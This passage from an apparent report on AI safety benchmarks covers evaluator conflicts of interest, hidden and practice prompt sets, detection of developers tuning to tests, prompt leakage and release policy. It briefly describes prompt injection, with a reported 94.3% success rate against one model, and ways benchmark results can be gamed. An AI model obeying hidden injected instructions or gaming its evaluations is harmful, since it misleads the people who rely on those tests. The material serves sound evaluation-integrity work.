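Scale AI (2025) announced an agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025. The partners planned to share data, build benchmarks, carry out red teaming, develop safety standards and advise on implementing Korea's AI Basic Act. In 2026 they published ROK-FORTRESS, the comparison of English and Korean prompts discussed earlier. Scale, which has developers as customers, is therefore helping to write tests, standards and policy advice that affect them. Scale didn't say in the announcement who decides what to publish,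 or whether it must disclose its work for the developers it tests.

Bias could arise unintentionally. If the same red-teamers write safety training data for one developer and test prompts for a public benchmark, that developer's models will have been trained on material similar to the test. A company may also hesitate to publish a result that would upset a large customer. These are risks rather than findings about Scale.

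The main defence of using these companies is that they already have the experts. An institute that avoided the companies would have to find and vet its own chemists, red-teamers and bilingual reviewers. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, makes a version of this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, saying that Scale knew how to build evaluations, while the US government's AI standards centre understood the risks and could bring people together.

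Their first joint benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a possible misuse. The government chose the subject, and Fenkell says it must also analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This limits Scale's influence, but Scale still ran the tests and announced the findings.

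Other arrangements give developers more control. When Scale AI became an outside evaluator for the US institute, developers could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government. The institute could therefore receive mostly flattering results.

Developers' views can also influence a test without any pressure from them. Scale AI wrote its own definitions of harm for *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard it retired in January 2025, but it chose prompts for harms that model providers would usually agree to guard against. A harm that most providers tolerated was therefore unlikely to be included.

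Public prompts offer some protection against favouritism. Anyone who suspects that Scale favoured Meta's models in FORTRESS can rerun the 500 public prompts and score the responses with the published rubrics.

Gray Swan (2026), which tests models privately for developers, says it funds its public Frontier Hazard Tracker itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. But it built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which develops its own models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that an Nvidia model did worst on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material the model reads. The attacks succeeded against it 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan was evidently willing to publish a bad result for a partner, although this test was not one of the 12 they built together.

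Sellers of safety products have the opposite incentive. AIM Intelligence (2026), one of the companies behind XL-SafetyBench, sells filters and red-teaming services, so alarming results could bring it customers. Readers therefore need to know both who paid a benchmark's builders and what those builders sell.

### Hidden, practice and reserve prompts

AILuminate's practice prompts let developers see what the test is like, and its hidden prompts help to reveal whether they have tuned their systems to it. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four versions of the test:

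| Test | Prompts | Access to prompts | Judge | Results publishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open licence | Open model, such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | On request | Open model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | On request | Confidential | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Secret | Confidential | Yes |

Ghosh and colleagues say the demo prompts are a tenth of the practice set, and MLCommons said the same when it released them. *Technical Users* instead calls them a sample of the official test. This is probably a mistake, but if it were true, a tenth of the secret prompts would be public.

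A tester can look for tuning in four steps:

1. Draw the practice and hidden prompts at random from the same pool, so that they are about equally difficult.
2. Let developers work with the practice prompts only.
3. Run the finished system on both sets with the same judge. If Llama Guard scores one set and the confidential judges score the other, a gap may come from the judges.
4. Compare the two rates, and repeat the comparison on a model that can't have trained on the practice prompts.

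Suppose a system gives unsafe answers to 60 of the 12,000 practice prompts (0.5%) and 180 of the 12,000 hidden ones (1.5%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.25 percentage points, so an explanation is needed. The results for an older model correct for any difference in difficulty:

tuning effect = (hidden rate − practice rate for the system) − (hidden rate − practice rate for the older model)

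If the older model gives unsafe answers to 4.0% of the practice prompts and 4.2% of the hidden ones, the tuning effect is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 points.

Outsiders can estimate a similar gap for FORTRESS, because Knight and colleagues published about half of its prompts and kept the rest private. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a risk score of 14.09 on the 500 public prompts and 12.96 on the full set of about 1,010. If both figures are for the same version of the model, its average on the private prompts was about 11.9. The model came out before FORTRESS and could not have trained on the published prompts, so the private ones are probably slightly easier, at least for this model. A newer model that did equally well on both halves might therefore have learned from the public prompts.

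AILuminate assigns prompts to its practice and official sets at random, which can hide a broader kind of tuning. Suppliers could write several variants of one seed prompt, and some may end up in each set. A developer that trains on the practice variants will then improve its results on both sets, leaving little gap between them. Keeping all the variants of a seed in the same set would make this tuning easier to detect.

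MLCommons asks developers to get in touch if their practice and official grades differ significantly, but grades are too coarse to reveal much tuning to the practice test. With a reference score of 2%, a system that scores 1.1% on the practice test and 2.9% on the official one gets "Good" on both. Comparing the scores would reveal the difference.

#### When hidden prompts leak

The official test sends the hidden prompts to whoever runs the system, so a developer that runs a closed model on its own servers receives all 12,000 and could record them. MLCommons said in its launch announcement, carried by insideHPC, that none of the developers' models had advance knowledge of the prompts. That is plausible for a first test, but by the second test the developer has already received them.

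According to Ghosh and colleagues' list of safeguards, MLCommons doesn't search the internet for leaked prompts or add canary strings. It holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set to see whether systems do worse on them than on the old ones.

Testers can run open models on their own computers, so the prompts never reach the developer. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a sequestered environment that serves a similar purpose. But if the developer of a closed model refuses to hand over the weights, the tester has to rely on a promise not to record the prompts.

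### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Outsiders can't check the prompts in a secret dataset, so mistakes could remain in it for years. FutureHouse could dispute answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because it could read the questions. Tattle noticed American targets of hate in another supplier's Hindi prompts, which it could see only because MLCommons gave it a sample.

A representative public sample partly solves the problem of auditing hidden prompts. If auditors found 60 faulty prompts among AILuminate's 1,200 demo prompts, they could estimate a fault rate of 5%, plus or minus about 1.2 percentage points. The practice and official sets came from the same pool, so the estimate would also apply to the hidden prompts, at least until MLCommons replaced many of them. Auditors would need a separate sample for each language, and native speakers to read it.

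The judges are harder to check. Developers can see how the judges classified each answer in the practice test, but they probably can't publish a study of the judges' errors, because they are banned from publishing practice results. After an official test, developers receive only a grade report, so they can't point to particular answers they think the judges misclassified.

MLCommons could withhold the judges from developers and still let a few independent auditors examine the hidden prompts and verdicts under a confidentiality agreement. If the auditors published the judges' false-safe and false-unsafe rates for each language, readers could correct the scores without seeing the prompts.

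### Releasing dangerous prompts

Builders also have to consider whether publishing the prompts could do harm. An attacker learns very little from a blunt request for something illegal, but more from a disguised prompt that has worked on several models, because it may still work on others. A rubric can reveal more than either if it lists the details a workable weapon requires. Builders could therefore publish prompts about defamation or fraud while withholding the rubrics for chemical and biological weapons.

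The simplest way to release a dataset is under an open licence. tech.africa describes the African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark as a public collection of validated attacks. Researchers without money or connections can use a public collection immediately, and native speakers can correct its mistakes. Attackers can also use it, and developers can train on it. MLCommons discourages training on AILuminate's demo prompts, but it released them under an open licence.

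Training on a public dataset ruins it as a test but may make models safer. This trade-off can be reasonable in a language with almost no safety data. If developers trained on all the African benchmark's Swahili attacks and their models stopped helping with fraud in Swahili, users would benefit even though the benchmark could no longer measure the improvement.

Releasing only some prompts, as with FORTRESS, keeps a hidden test set but requires enough prompts to divide. Releasing half of the African benchmark's Swahili tests would still leave about 700 hidden. The ten smallest languages average at most 21 tests each, so releasing half would leave about ten per language, and the 95% margin of error for a score on those could be as large as 31 percentage points. The builders would need to commission more prompts in these languages before holding any back.

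When a dataset is available only on request, as AILuminate's full practice set is, the owner can turn away people with no good reason to have the prompts. But the owner also decides who counts as a legitimate researcher, and a small university group may find it harder to prove its legitimacy than a large developer would. Nor can the owner prevent an approved recipient from sharing a copy. Builders who choose this method should publish their criteria for access and let rejected applicants appeal.

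### System cards and the EU code

Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica. Developers usually publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. If a developer reports only that a model gave "98% safe answers on multilingual prompts", readers can't tell whether the prompts were in French or Hausa, who wrote them or who judged the answers.

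MLCommons' publication rules are a better model for reporting. Anyone who states an official AILuminate grade must give the system, language, benchmark and version, and the date they retrieved the result. For other third-party datasets, a card should also list who ran the test, whether the prompts were public and which judge scored the answers, with separate results for each language.

MLCommons lets developers state only the overall grade, so a system card could correctly report "Good" without mentioning a "Poor" grade for self-harm. Readers would have to look up the grades for each hazard on MLCommons' website.

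The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Signatories that develop the most capable models, which EU law classes as posing systemic risk, agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess these risks in addition to doing their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been assessed, and when the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to look.

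The code also asks signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release. They should not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find, and they should not train on evaluators' prompts without permission. This last commitment addresses the risk that a developer will record hidden prompts during a test, but an evaluator may have trouble proving that a signatory broke it.

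The code does not guarantee an independent safety test in every language or for every harm. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. AILuminate's hazards only partly overlap with these, and a developer could meet the commitment on outside evaluation without anyone testing how its model responds to a suicidal user in Bengali. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so the public may never learn which prompts or languages the evaluators used.
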